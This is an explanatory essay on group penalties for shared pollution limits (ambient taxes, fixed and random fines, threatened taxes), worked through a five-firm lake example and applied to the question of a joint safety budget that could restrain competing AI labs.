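# Shared pollution limits enforced by penalties, and whether they could restrain competing AI labs

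## The shared-pollution dilemma and the idea of a safety budget for AI labs

A shared pollution limit caps the total amount of a pollutant that several polluters may release into one lake, river or stretch of air, without fixing each polluter's share. Economists study such limits because each polluter keeps all the profit from its pollution but bears only part of the damage, so a self-interested polluter releases more than is best for the group. One remedy is to charge every polluter when the total exceeds the limit. Under the right conditions, this charge makes restraint each polluter's own best choice, even though nobody has measured how much each one released.

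Leading AI labs seem to be in a similar position to polluters sharing a lake. Each gains customers and investors by moving fast. If speed also raises the chance of a catastrophe, the harm would extend beyond the lab that caused it. Whether a shared limit backed by penalties could restrain the labs depends on how similar the two situations are.

### The prisoners' dilemma with many players

Game theorists describe the polluters' trap as a version of the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the game to early 1950, when Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences to explain the idea to psychologists. An interrogator questions two suspects separately. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. If both stay silent they serve one year each,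 and if both confess they serve five. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does. He serves five years instead of ten if the other confesses, and none instead of one if the other stays silent. So both confess and serve five years each, when they could have served one by staying silent.

In an N-person prisoners' dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. *The Decision to Pollute* (Dawes, Delay and Chaplin, 1973) applies this reasoning to a common pasture, an example that goes back to William Forster Lloyd in 1833. Ten herders each graze one 100-pound sheep. If one herder adds a second sheep, there is less grass for each animal and every sheep's weight falls to 90 pounds. That herder now owns 180 pounds of sheep, a gain of 80, while the other nine lose 10 pounds each, so the total falls by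 10 pounds. Every herder has the same reason to add a sheep.

The outcome in which everybody defects is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing its choice alone. John Nash defined the concept in 1950 and proved that such equilibria exist in a broad class of games. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) describes this result as the basis of game theory's default notion of a solution. An equilibrium need not be good for the players.

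### Five firms on one lake

Suppose that five identical firms stand on the shore of a lake. Each chooses how much to emit, a number e, and E stands for the sum of all five choices. A firm's payoff is

10e − e²/2 − E

The first two terms are the profit from production, which rises with emissions but with diminishing returns. At a level e, a little more emission earns the firm 10 − e per unit. The last term is the damage, since every unit in the lake costs every firm 1, whoever released it (each firm might have to clean the water it draws).

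A firm that emits a little more gains 10 − e per unit and loses 1 per unit through its own use of the lake, so it increases its emissions until the two are equal, at e = 9. The other four firms' emissions also reduce its payoff, but by an amount it cannot change, so 9 is its best choice however much they emit. However, each unit emitted reduces the payoff of each of the five firms by 1, for a total loss of 5, so the group does best where 10 − e equals 5, at e = 5 for each firm.

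If all five choose 5, the total is 25 and each earns 50 − 12.5 − 25 = 12.5. If all choose 9, the total is 45 and each earns 90 − 40.5 − 45 = 4.5. A lone defector, at 9 while the others hold to 5, earns 20.5. A lone cooperator, at 5 while the others run at 9, ends up at −3.5. The cases in between follow from the same formula:

| Other firms that choose 5 (the rest choose 9) | Payoff from choosing 5 | Payoff from choosing 9 |
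|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 20.5 |

In every row, choosing 9 pays a firm 8 more than choosing 5, because it adds 12 in profit and only 4 in damage to that firm. It also costs the other four firms 4 each, but the firm doesn't count that 16 when it chooses. This is an N-person prisoners' dilemma, and its only Nash equilibrium is for all five firms to choose 9.

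This equilibrium is unusually robust because a firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do. That follows from the simplifying assumption that each unit of pollution does the same damage however dirty the lake already is. If the damage per unit grew as the lake got dirtier, each firm would do best to emit less when the others emitted more, so it would have to guess their emissions. The firms would still over-pollute, because each would still ignore the harm to its neighbours.

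The trap also gets worse as the number of firms grows. A firm alone on the lake would choose 9, and rightly, because it would bear all the damage. With five firms the best common level is 5, but they still choose 9. Add a sixth identical firm and the payoff when all choose 9 drops from 4.5 to −4.5, so every firm loses money and none has a reason to stop. Dawes and colleagues found the same pattern in a somewhat different model, in which each added sheep takes 1 per cent off the original worth of every animal. The whole flock can be worth at most as much as 25 sheep on fresh grass. Two equally wealthy owners stop adding sheep when the flock is worth about 22, six when it is worth 12, and fifty when it is worth 2. The result is worse when wealth is unequal, because the owners with the fewest sheep lose least from the decline of the pasture and go on adding longest.

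This argument is algebraic and assumes that players pursue only their own payoff. Dawes and colleagues admitted that they did not yet have hard evidence that people behave as the model predicts.

### A ceiling on the total

The five firms do best as a group when they emit a total of 25 units into the lake, so let 25 be the ceiling, the limit on the total harm the group may cause. A regulator could forbid each firm to emit more than 5 units, or require only that the five together emit no more than 25.

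A limit of 5 per firm and a ceiling of 25 on the total are different rules. Four firms at 4 and one at 9 also make 25. The lake is just as clean, but the firm at 9 now earns 24.5 and the other four earn 7 each, for a group total of 52.5 instead of the 62.5 under equal shares. When firms are identical, dividing the total unevenly therefore lowers the group's earnings and can cause quarrels. Uneven division becomes useful when firms differ, because those that can cut pollution cheaply can do more of the cutting. The two rules also differ when a new firm arrives. If a sixth firm obeys a limit of 5, total pollution rises to 30, while a ceiling of 25 requires all six to keep their combined pollution within 25.

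A regulator often can't measure how much each firm pollutes, so it can't simply limit or tax each one. When rain washes fertiliser off a hundred fields into a lake, for example, there is no pipe to meter. A sample from the lake gives the total in an afternoon, but it doesn't show who is responsible. A reading of 29 could come from one firm emitting 9 and four emitting 5 each, or from five firms emitting 5.8 each.

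Segerson (2022), in *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management*, gives this difficulty of monitoring individuals as one of several reasons for policies based on a group's performance. Another is that the harm may not be divisible into shares that can be attributed to individuals. In one of her examples outside farming, fisheries managers put the whole Hawaiian swordfish fleet under one limit for the sea turtles that its vessels catch by accident. Managers typically enforce a limit of this kind by closing the fishery to everyone. A government may also threaten an entire industry with costly rules unless its combined emissions fall. In each case the regulator bases the consequence on the group's total, which is the one number it can observe. This is a group penalty, a charge on every member that depends on that total and not on the member's own conduct. Segerson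 cautions that such schemes are themselves collective action problems, because a firm that cuts its emissions pays the full cost of the cut but shares the benefit with firms that did nothing.

### What a safety budget would count

A safety budget applies the idea of a pollution ceiling to AI by limiting the total risk that a set of AI developers may create between them. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for continuously estimating an AI system's risk, uses the similar phrase "risk budget" more narrowly, to cover the datasets, hardware and models inside a single system. The parts and the total can differ there too, since one component can exceed its allowance while the whole system stays within budget because another component uses less than its allowance.

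AI risk has no agreed unit comparable to kilograms of phosphorus for lake pollution, and some of the candidate units can't be added together as kilograms can.

Computing power is the easiest unit to add up across labs. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a set of proposals called *How to pace the US frontier*. It proposes that the government require each company to use, for example, at least 70 per cent of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes. That leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable. A safety budget in this unit would cap the total computing power that all the labs use for training and capability research. But computing power is only a rough proxy for danger. The AI Futures Project points out that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time early, when capabilities are fairly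 low, while extra time is most valuable later, when the systems are strongest.

A second candidate is the amount by which capability exceeds safety. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms and a safety threshold that rises steadily as research on controlling AI advances. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a common disaster whose likelihood rises or stays the same as the gap widens. The danger depends on whichever firm is ahead, not on a sum across firms, and the firm behind can advance without adding to it until it takes the lead. A shared limit on capability in excess of safety would therefore in practice be a limit on the leader. On a lake that worked like this, only the dirtiest firm would matter, and the other four could pollute up to its level without adding to the harm. Segerson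 notes that individual actions are usually added up to give a group result, but that other rules exist, including ones in which a single member decides the outcome.

The third candidate is the estimated probability of catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses "risk ceiling" for a cap on the monthly hazard, which is the chance that a catastrophe occurs in a given month if none has occurred before. This is the closest match to the lake, because hazards from independent sources add together much as tonnes of phosphorus do. The best-known proposal, however, limits each company's risk rather than the total. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an illustration, that no company should incur more than a 1 per cent existential risk per month. If the risks are independent, three compliant companies at that limit would reach a combined probability of about 40 per cent after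 seventeen months, and five would reach it after ten. A safety budget would limit the combined risk and require the companies, or a regulator, to divide it. However, no instrument can measure total AI risk directly, as is possible with phosphorus.

The incentive behind the lake example also appears in models of AI competition. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a catastrophe that starts at any lab destroys what every lab stood to gain, but each lab counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed adds. Gan calls this the hazard externality. Similarly, a firm on the lake counts only 1 of the 5 units of damage it does. Unlike the firms, the labs in Gan's model also compete for a commercial prize.

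### Why the question arose in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone and that the tools to deliberately slow the whole field do not exist. Two months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies in democratic countries should coordinate to limit the rate of progress. Critics such as Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

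As of early December 2026, no group of labs has adopted a safety budget. The closest thing to a joint commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, includes controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, as Gan observes. Anthropic has since delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But Anthropic acted alone, and in the lake example a firm that holds back alone ends up with −3.5, as shown in the first row of the table.

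Whether a shared ceiling with penalties could do better depends on two questions. The first is which penalties, with which payoffs, keep self-interested polluters under a ceiling. Theorems about pollution settle much of this, and experiments test whether people behave as the theorems assume. The second is whether AI labs meet the conditions those theorems require, and the evidence on this is mostly recent models and proposals.

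The labs may not be in a prisoners' dilemma at all. They can race, which means developing AI at full speed, or pace, which means holding development back so that safety work keeps up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not, much as on the lake. At intermediate hazards both are equilibria, and at high hazards racing stops being one because each firm has too much to lose. So the kind of game a safety budget would have to change depends partly on the size of the danger, which the labs and their critics disagree about.

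## How a penalty on the whole group makes restraint pay

### Teams that share what they produce

The theory of group penalties began with teams of workers. Suppose five partners do a job together and split the income equally, and nobody can see how hard any one of them works. An extra hour of work brings in 50 dollars, but the partner who works it receives only 10. If she values her free hour at 20 dollars, she goes home, even though the five together would have been 30 dollars better off if she had stayed.

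Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that no rule for dividing a team's output among its members can lead all of them to work the efficient amount. The main reason is that a member works the efficient amount only if an extra dollar of output raises her own pay by a full dollar. In a team of five, total pay would have to rise by five dollars for every extra dollar produced, but the team has only that one dollar to hand out. Economists call a scheme "budget-balancing" if it pays out exactly what comes in, and the theorem rules out every such scheme for people who care only about their average payoff.

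A team can prevent shirking by agreeing in advance to a contract that Rasmusen (1987) describes in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*. If output reaches the level that efficient work by everyone would produce, the members share it. If it falls even slightly short, each of them gets nothing. A partner who skips an hour then loses her entire share instead of a fifth of 50 dollars.

After a shortfall, every member would rather cancel the contract and divide the money, so the group needs an outsider who has a claim to the money and will insist on it. Holmstrom saw this as a reason for firms to have owners who are not also the workers, because an owner can run an incentive scheme that doesn't balance the budget. Rasmusen warns that an outsider who collects when the team fails has an interest in its failure.

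### A charge that rises with the total

Polluters on a lake are a team whose joint output is pollution. Meran and Schwalbe (1987) and, independently, Segerson (1988), in *Uncertainty and incentives for nonpoint pollution control*, applied the team result to pollution whose individual sources a regulator can't measure. The regulator is the outsider in this case. It doesn't have to return the penalties it collects to the polluters, so the budget need not balance.

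Millock and Salanié (2005), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate*, summarise the condition for efficiency: each polluter must bear the full cost to society of a little more pollution. On the lake that cost is 5 per unit, of which a firm left to itself counts only 1. Now let the regulator charge every firm t for each unit by which the total, E, exceeds the ceiling of 25. This is a proportional group penalty, which economists call an ambient tax. Above the ceiling, the payoff of a firm that emits e becomes

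10e − e²/2 − E − t(E − 25)

One more unit earns the firm 10 − e in profit, costs it 1 through dirtier water and adds t to its penalty. The firm stops where these balance:

10 − e = 1 + t

The group does best where 10 − e = 5. The two conditions are the same when t = 4, the part of the harm that the firm had been ignoring.

Suppose that the other four firms emit 5 each. A firm that moves from 5 to 6 gains 4.5 in profit, loses 1 through the water and pays a penalty of 4, so it ends up 0.5 worse off. If it moves from 5 to 4 it gives up 5.5 in profit and saves only 1, because there was no penalty to avoid. Its best reply is to stay at 5. With the penalty included, the payoffs from the two levels in the original dilemma become:

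| Other firms that choose 5 (the rest choose 9) | Payoff from choosing 5 | Payoff from choosing 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −67.5 | −75.5 |
| 1 | −47.5 | −55.5 |
| 2 | −27.5 | −35.5 |
| 3 | −7.5 | −15.5 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 4.5 |

Choosing 9 used to pay a firm 8 more than choosing 5 in every row. It now pays 8 less.

In the case Segerson sets out in the 2022 review, the harm falls entirely on outsiders, such as a town downstream. Since the polluters bear none of it, the right rate is the whole marginal harm at the efficient level of pollution. If each unit of pollution cost the town 5, the rate would be 5.

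Adding firms doesn't weaken this penalty the way adding partners shrank each partner's share of her own work, because each firm pays the full rate on the whole excess. If the regulator instead levied a single charge of 4 per unit and split the bill equally among the five firms, each would pay 0.8 for an extra unit and emit 8.2, bringing the total to 41. *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden* (Karp, 1998) makes the general point that the smaller the fraction of total pollution each firm pays for, the higher the rate must be to reach a given target.

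For the town downstream, the correct rate is 5 however many firms there are. On the lake, the correct rate rises with the number of firms. It goes from 4 to 5 when a sixth firm arrives, because each unit of pollution then harms one more firm.

Large numbers do cause a different problem, because a polluter responds to the charge only if it realises that its own emissions change the total. Karp gives the example of cars, which are so numerous that each driver can reasonably assume their own driving won't affect the city's smog. The driver would then treat the charge as a fixed cost and drive as before. Karp therefore limits the analysis to small groups, such as farmers in one watershed. A handful of leading AI labs would be much more like the farmers than the drivers.

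### A fixed penalty and the pivotal firm

The regulator could also announce a fixed group penalty, a flat sum that every firm owes whenever the total passes 25, however small the excess. The penalty must be at least 8, because that is the most a firm can gain by defecting alone (20.5 instead of 12.5). At exactly 8, the firm gains nothing by defecting, and above 8 it does strictly better by complying. With a penalty of 10, for example, a lone defector ends up with 10.5.

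The regulator can set the rate of 4 from the harm that a unit of pollution does, but to set the sum of 8 it needs to know the firms' profits, which they have reason to misstate. With either penalty, it needs to know about profits to put the ceiling in the right place. In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, the working paper behind the 1988 article, Segerson (1985) says the scheme's main disadvantage is that the regulator needs estimates of the damage, of each polluter's costs and of how each polluter's efforts affect the water.

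Both penalties deter because each firm is pivotal: its own choice decides whether the total passes the ceiling. If four firms emit 5 units each, they use 20 of the 25 units, and everybody pays if the fifth emits more than 5. All five firms are in this position at once, so each weighs its private gain against a full penalty and can't count on anyone else to prevent it.

A firm's incentive to hold back depends on what the others emit. If the other four emitted only 16 between them, a firm could emit 9 without penalty, and would. If the others have already exceeded the ceiling, the proportional penalty still gives the firm a reason to hold back, because each unit it emits adds 4 to its bill. But the firm owes the fixed penalty whatever it does, which is why Segerson's review warns that a fixed penalty also allows an equilibrium in which nobody cuts pollution.

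Weather makes it uncertain which firms are pivotal. Rain can push the total over the ceiling when every firm has complied, and a dry month can keep it under when a firm has defected. In the 1985 paper, Segerson therefore multiplies the fixed penalty by how much a firm's own conduct changes the probability of passing the ceiling. If one more unit of pollution raises that probability by ten percentage points, a fixed penalty of 40 discourages it as much as a charge of 4 per unit.

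### What the theorem establishes

The established result is that a suitable group penalty makes the efficient outcome a Nash equilibrium. Segerson's review notes that a regulator can design such a penalty for a group of any size. Millock and Salanié list three assumptions behind the result: everyone can observe total pollution, perhaps with some error; each polluter chooses alone, taking the others' choices as given; and polluters are risk-neutral, meaning they care about average payoffs and not how much those payoffs vary. Under these assumptions, the regulator would gain nothing from information about individual emissions.

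That result is strong, but it applies to a different game from the one the firms started with. Once the regulator adds either penalty, a firm does worse by defecting than by complying when the others comply, so the game is no longer an N-person prisoners' dilemma. The firms haven't become more cooperative, and each would immediately return to 9 without the penalty. The theorem shows what an authority can achieve if it can change the firms' payoffs. It doesn't support the claim that self-interested players will restrain one another in the original dilemma.

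Segerson's 2022 review covers only schemes that a regulator designs and imposes from outside. It leaves out problems between nations because no central authority exists to impose a policy on them. A safety budget for AI labs in one country would fall within that scope if a government backed it with penalties, but not if the labs merely promised to pay them.

Governments have rarely used group penalties, even for pollution. Millock and Salanié knew of few real ambient taxes in 2005. The closest American example they found was the Everglades Forever Act, under which land taxes rise automatically if the region misses its target for cutting phosphorus. Karp mentions a similar policy that taxes dairies if the water in Florida's Lake Okeechobee fails to meet quality goals.

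### Payments larger than the harm

The features that make the penalty effective also make it expensive. Suppose one firm emits 9 under the proportional penalty while the other four stay at 5. The total is 29, so each of the five firms owes 16 and the regulator collects 80, although the extra 4 units caused only 20 in harm. The four compliant firms end up worse off than the defector, at −7.5 each against 4.5, because they pay the same penalty without earning the extra profit. Segerson concedes in a 1985 paper that a pure penalty offers no way to compensate "good" polluters.

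The penalty money must also leave the group. If the regulator returned the 80 in equal parts, each firm would get back the 16 it had paid, and emitting 9 would be profitable again. Refunding a fixed penalty has the same effect. This is a practical case of Holmstrom's theorem, in which a group of firms that fines itself and puts the money in a common fund to be shared equally has no deterrent.

If every firm paid 4 on each unit in the lake, starting from the first, emitting 5 would be its best choice whatever the others did. That is a firmer incentive than a charge only on units above 25 provides. But at the efficient total of 25, each firm would owe 100 while earning 12.5. The regulator would collect 500 for pollution that does 125 of harm, and the firms would close or move away. Segerson observed in 1985 that farmers can escape such a tax only by giving up farming. Starting the charge at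 the efficient total avoids driving firms out, because nobody pays anything as long as everyone complies.

Karp found that the burden can shrink by itself if the rate rises whenever pollution exceeds the target and falls whenever pollution is below it. If the rate drops by 1, a firm that pays on all 25 units saves 25, while a firm that pays only on its own 5 units saves 5. Firms under the group charge therefore work harder to lower the rate, and it settles at a lower level. If they are patient enough, or the rate adjusts quickly enough, each pays less in the long run than it would under an ordinary tax on its own emissions.

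### Subsidies and collusion

A regulator might soften the scheme by paying firms when the total falls below the ceiling. In the simplest version, each firm pays 4 for every unit above 25 and receives 4 for every unit below. A firm acting alone still does best at 5 units. But if all five firms on the lake agree to shut down, the total falls 25 units below the ceiling, and each firm collects 100 for producing nothing, compared with 12.5 for running efficiently. The regulator then pays out 500 to avoid harm worth 125.

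Segerson explained in the 1985 paper that the trouble arises because each polluter in effect gets credit for the entire reduction. The paper's remedy was to combine a low rate of tax and subsidy with a fixed penalty large enough to preserve the incentive. The 2022 review adds that firms can't gain by colluding if there are no subsidies and the penalties begin exactly at the efficient total, because they already pay nothing at that level and would save nothing by cutting further.

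Collusion can also distort a pure tax. The firms upstream of the town each pay a tax of 5 on every unit in the river. Acting separately, each firm emits 5 units. If they decide together, they stop production, because each unit costs the five of them 25 in tax, which is more than any unit earns. A rate of 1 would have been enough to bring the colluding firms to 5 units each.

Millock and Salanié studied a regulator who doesn't know whether a group of firms is cooperative. A group tax alone charges cooperative groups too much and uncooperative ones too little. They propose letting each group choose between a low tax on its total emissions and an ordinary tax on each firm's emissions, which requires monitoring. Cooperative groups would choose the first and uncooperative groups the second. Emissions would then be efficient in both, but the regulator would still have to monitor firms in the uncooperative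 groups.

### Fining one firm at random

In 1991, Xepapadeas proposed a scheme that avoids the large collective bill. The regulator subsidises cuts in pollution. If total pollution is too high, it fines one firm, chosen at random regardless of who polluted, and gives the money to the others. Xepapadeas believed this would produce efficient behaviour and balance the budget.

In the lake example, ignoring the subsidy and assuming a fine of 40, a firm that defects has a one-in-five chance of losing 40 and a four-in-five chance of receiving 10, a quarter of another firm's fine. On average these cancel out, so the firm keeps the full 8 that it gains by polluting. This is another instance of Holmstrom's theorem. Herriges, Govindasamy and Shogren (1992), in *Budget Balancing Incentive Mechanisms*, showed that the scheme can't secure compliance from risk-neutral firms.

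There are two ways to repair it. Kritikos suggested in 1993 that the regulator should keep the fine. The expected cost of defecting is then a fifth of 40, or 8, which deters a firm as much as a fixed penalty of 8 on every firm. Herriges and colleagues took the other repair from Rasmusen. It still shares the fine among the other firms, but relies on the firms' dislike of risk. A firm that earns 12.5 might not survive a loss of 40, and a four-in-five chance of receiving 10 does little to make up for that risk. Rasmusen proved that an efficient scheme with a balanced budget exists if the members are sufficiently risk-averse, or if the punishment can be large enough.

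Rasmusen also found that the lottery that deters best is a "massacre", in which every member but one, chosen at random, pays and that one collects all the money. In the "scapegoat" version, by contrast, one member pays the rest. In a massacre on the lake, four firms would lose 40 each and the fifth would collect 160. The average gain is still zero, but no other lottery with the same maximum loss is as risky. Among identical members, if any budget-balancing scheme can achieve efficiency, the massacre can.

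A scapegoat lottery has one practical advantage over a collective penalty, because the winners will oppose any attempt to cancel the result once the draw has taken place. Before the draw, all the members would prefer to call it off, so Rasmusen recommends holding it immediately after the bad outcome, or even before anyone knows the outcome.

The refunded fine works only if companies are risk-averse, and large companies may not be. Shareholders who own pieces of many firms are little affected when one of them is unlucky, so a company that acts for such shareholders would be close to risk-neutral, and the fine would not work on it.

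Alpízar, Requate and Schram (2004), in *Collective versus Random Fining*, compared the two kinds of fine in an experiment with Costa Rican coffee-mill managers and students. Participants played in pairs, and each chose to remove zero to three units of pollution. The efficient choice was two. If a pair removed fewer than four units in total, either both players shared a fine of 34 or one player, chosen at random, paid all of it and lost the subsidy. The researchers did not give the fine to the other player, so the two versions had the same expected payoffs.

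Depending on the round, between 33 and 68 per cent of pairs played an equilibrium, whereas the theory predicts 100 per cent. No other combination of choices was as common. After allowing for the order of play, the researchers could not detect a difference between the two fines. When they strayed from equilibrium, managers tended to remove too much pollution and students too little. However, the incentive to comply was weak, since a player whose partner removed two units earned 74 points by doing the same and 72 by removing only one. It is also easy to work out who defected in a pair, which removes much of the problem that group penalties are meant to solve.

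### Firms that compete for the same customers

The firms on the lake affect one another only through the water. Most real polluters also sell to the same buyers, so when a charge leads one firm to produce less, its rivals may produce more. *Emission Control in an n-Firm Oligopoly Game with Product Differentiation* (Matsumoto and Szidarovszky, 2025) examines whether a group charge still reduces pollution in that case.

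In the model, firms sell similar but not identical products. Each decides how much to make and how much to spend on cleaner technology. If total pollution exceeds a standard, every firm pays a charge on the whole excess, and if it falls short, every firm receives a reward at the same rate. A firm does best to eliminate a fraction of its pollution equal to half the rate times its output, so larger firms choose cleaner technology. At a rate of 1, for example, a firm that makes one unit eliminates half of its pollution.

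If the firms are identical, raising the charge rate within the model's limits always reduces total pollution, however many firms there are. Matsumoto and Szidarovszky also proved this for two or three firms that differ in the size of their markets. For four and five non-identical firms, they had only numerical examples, which they stress don't establish a general rule. The model also doesn't determine the best rate.

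The effect of a group charge also depends on how firms compete. In Matsumoto and Szidarovszky's model, firms choose quantities and the market determines prices. When firms set prices instead, Ganguli and Raju found in 2012 that a higher group charge can increase total pollution, even with only two firms. Ishikawa and colleagues concluded in 2019 that with four or more such firms, whether a higher charge raises or lowers pollution depends on the number of firms and how easily customers can switch between them. AI labs sell close substitutes and compete partly on price, so even a correctly measured charge on their combined risk might not reduce that risk.

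## Why the same penalty can leave everyone polluting

A suitable group penalty makes restraint an equilibrium, but there may be others. Under some penalties, the five firms on the lake can reach an equally stable equilibrium in which they all pollute fully and pay the penalty every year.

### A penalty that no firm can escape alone

Suppose the regulator has announced a fixed group penalty of 10 and all five firms emit 9. The total is 45, which is above the limit of 25, so every firm pays the penalty and ends up with −5.5. Even if one firm shut down completely, the other four would still emit 36, and it would owe 10 anyway. Each firm's best choice is therefore still to emit 9. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would make no difference, because no firm could avoid it by cutting back alone.

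All five firms would prefer the other equilibrium, in which each earns 12.5 and nobody pays a penalty, but doubt about one another keeps them from it. A firm that chooses 9 instead of 5 gains 8, and its choice triggers the penalty only if all four others have chosen 5. With a penalty of 10, choosing 5 is therefore worthwhile only if the firm thinks there is at least an 80 per cent chance that all four will comply. If the firms decide independently, each must be about 95 per cent likely to comply. With a penalty of 40, the required chance falls to 20 per cent, or about 67 per cent for each firm. Raising the penalty makes the good equilibrium less fragile but never removes the bad one.

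A higher penalty also makes unequal outcomes possible. At a penalty of 8, the five firms can share the 25 units in equilibrium only if each emits 5, because a firm with less would rather emit 9 and pay the penalty. At a penalty of 15, one firm can emit 9 while the other four emit 4 each, because any of the four would gain only 12.5 by emitting 9, which is less than the penalty.

In a small group, a large enough penalty can rule out the outcome in which every firm pollutes freely. Two firms alone on the lake would do best at 8 each, so the ceiling is 16. If one emitted 9, the other could still meet the ceiling by emitting 7, which would cost it only 2, so any penalty above 2 is enough. With three firms the ceiling is 21, and a firm whose two neighbours emit 9 each would have to cut to 3, at a cost of 18. With four firms the ceiling is 24, but if three emit 9 each, their total is already 27.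 The fourth can't prevent the penalty by cutting its own emissions, so no penalty is large enough to make it cut.

A more lenient ceiling helps for the same reason. If the regulator allowed the five firms 40 units instead of 25, one firm could bring the group within the limit by itself by emitting 4, and a penalty above 12.5 would make that worthwhile. Field studies reviewed by Segerson found that groups cooperate better if they start with an easy target and build up trust. Segerson also cites Weber's finding that large groups can stay coordinated if they start small, succeed for a while and then grow. Neither method removes the bad equilibrium once the ceiling returns to 25, but firms in a group with a record of compliance have less reason to expect it.

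### Why the rate has to be exact

A proportional group penalty doesn't have this trap, because every unit above the ceiling adds to the bill. It needs the right rate, however.

At a rate of exactly 4, the only equilibrium is for all five firms to emit 5. No firm wants to emit less than 5, because each unit up to that level earns at least as much as it costs, even when the total is above the ceiling. The total is therefore at least 25. If any firm emitted more than 5, the total would be above 25, but each firm does best by emitting 5 when the total is that high, so none emits more.

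A regulator that misjudges the rate gets a different result. At a rate of 3, each firm emits 6, the total is 30 and each firm pays 15. At a rate of 6, each firm would cut to 3 if the total were above the ceiling, but would expand towards 9 if it were below. The total therefore settles at 25, and any division of it that gives each firm between 3 and 9 is an equilibrium. For example, one firm can emit 9 and the other four 4 each. A firm at 4 would earn 6 from one more unit and pay 7, while the firm at 9 has no reason to change its emissions. The total stays at the ceiling, but the firms together earn less than they would with equal shares.

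A regulator that cares mostly about total pollution is safer setting the penalty rate too high than too low. The firms bear the cost of that caution, and the penalty alone doesn't determine which of them gets the large share.

The regulator could also find the rate by trial and error. Suppose it starts at 3 and adds 0.1 for every unit by which the total exceeds 25. The first year's total of 30 raises the rate to 3.5, the next year's 27.5 raises it to 3.75, and so on towards 4. Vossler, Suter and Poe (2013), in *Experimental evidence on dynamic pollution tax policies*, tested rules of this kind with 160 students at the University of Tennessee. In some versions players paid tax on their own emissions, and in others on the group's total. In every version, average pollution in the later rounds was statistically indistinguishable from the target, although the regulator didn't know the players'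 profits. The final tax rates varied widely. Vossler and colleagues explain this by differences between players, some of whom made extra cuts early to bring the rate down while others considered only the current round.

### A tax held in reserve

Governments often prefer to let an industry try to meet a target voluntarily first. *Nonpoint pollution control* (Segerson and Wu, 2006) models a group tax that starts only as a threat. A regulator announces a ceiling for the total pollution from a group of farms. If the farms stay within it for a set period, such as a year, they pay nothing and get the same offer for the next period. If they exceed it, the regulator studies their costs and imposes a permanent tax on total pollution, at the rate that meets the ceiling most cheaply. The regulator hopes the threat will make the farms comply, so that it never has to pay for the study.

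The outcome depends on the cutoff, the level of total pollution above which the regulator charges the tax. On the lake, suppose the ceiling and the cutoff are both 25 and the threatened rate is 4. A firm that emits 9 in the first year gains 8. The regulator then imposes the tax, and all the firms emit 5, which brings the total to 25, so nobody owes anything. The threat doesn't deter the firm, because it keeps its first-year gain and pays no tax.

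With a cutoff below the ceiling, the firms would go on paying after they had returned to 25. Segerson and Wu show that restraint is then an equilibrium if

cutoff ≤ ceiling − rC/t

where r is the interest rate, C is what a firm saves by skipping one year of restraint, and t is the tax rate. On the lake C is 8, so at an interest rate of 10 per cent the cutoff must be 24.8 or lower. At 24.8 each firm would pay 0.8 a year for ever, which is worth 8 today and exactly cancels the gain from defecting. When the firms differ, the cutoff has to be low enough for the one with the highest costs.

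This still leaves the trap from the fixed penalty. If the other four firms emit 9 in the first year, the fifth can't prevent the tax, so it emits 9 too. The damage is limited because the tax takes effect the next year and brings the total down to 25. A lake might recover from one bad year, but one bad year could be far more serious if the limit were on the risk of a catastrophe.

A low cutoff also invites free riding, in which some firms leave the cutting to others. Suppose the cutoff is 23 and each firm would pay 8 a year under the tax. Four firms will then accept emitting 4 each while the fifth emits 9. Each of the four earns 7 a year. If one of them defected, it would earn 19.5 once and 4.5 a year afterwards. At 10 per cent interest, the one-off gain of 12.5 doesn't make up for losing 2.5 a year for ever. With identical firms, the regulator could avoid this by setting the cutoff at exactly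 24.8, but Segerson and Wu prove that no cutoff works when the firms' costs differ. A cutoff low enough to persuade the firm with the highest costs leaves the others with something to gain from avoiding the tax, so they are willing to make extra cuts, which a free rider can exploit.

Their solution is to make the tax retroactive. If the total exceeds the ceiling in the voluntary year, the firms owe tax on that year as well, and the regulator can now set the cutoff equal to the ceiling. When all five emit 9, each owes 80 for the 20 excess units. A firm that cuts to 5 lowers its own bill to 64, so it cuts even if nobody else does. This removes the bad equilibrium, because a firm now benefits from cutting even when the total stays above the ceiling. It also removes the free riding, since a firm that would owe nothing under the tax has no reason to do more than its share to avoid it. The firms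 behave as though the tax were already in force, but the regulator doesn't have to study their costs unless they miss the ceiling.

The argument assumes that the firms believe the threat. The regulator must be willing to pay for the study when it is needed, and it must renew the threat every year, or firms that had met the target once would stop trying. Segerson and Wu find that the same results hold if the government threatens to reduce a subsidy instead of imposing a tax.

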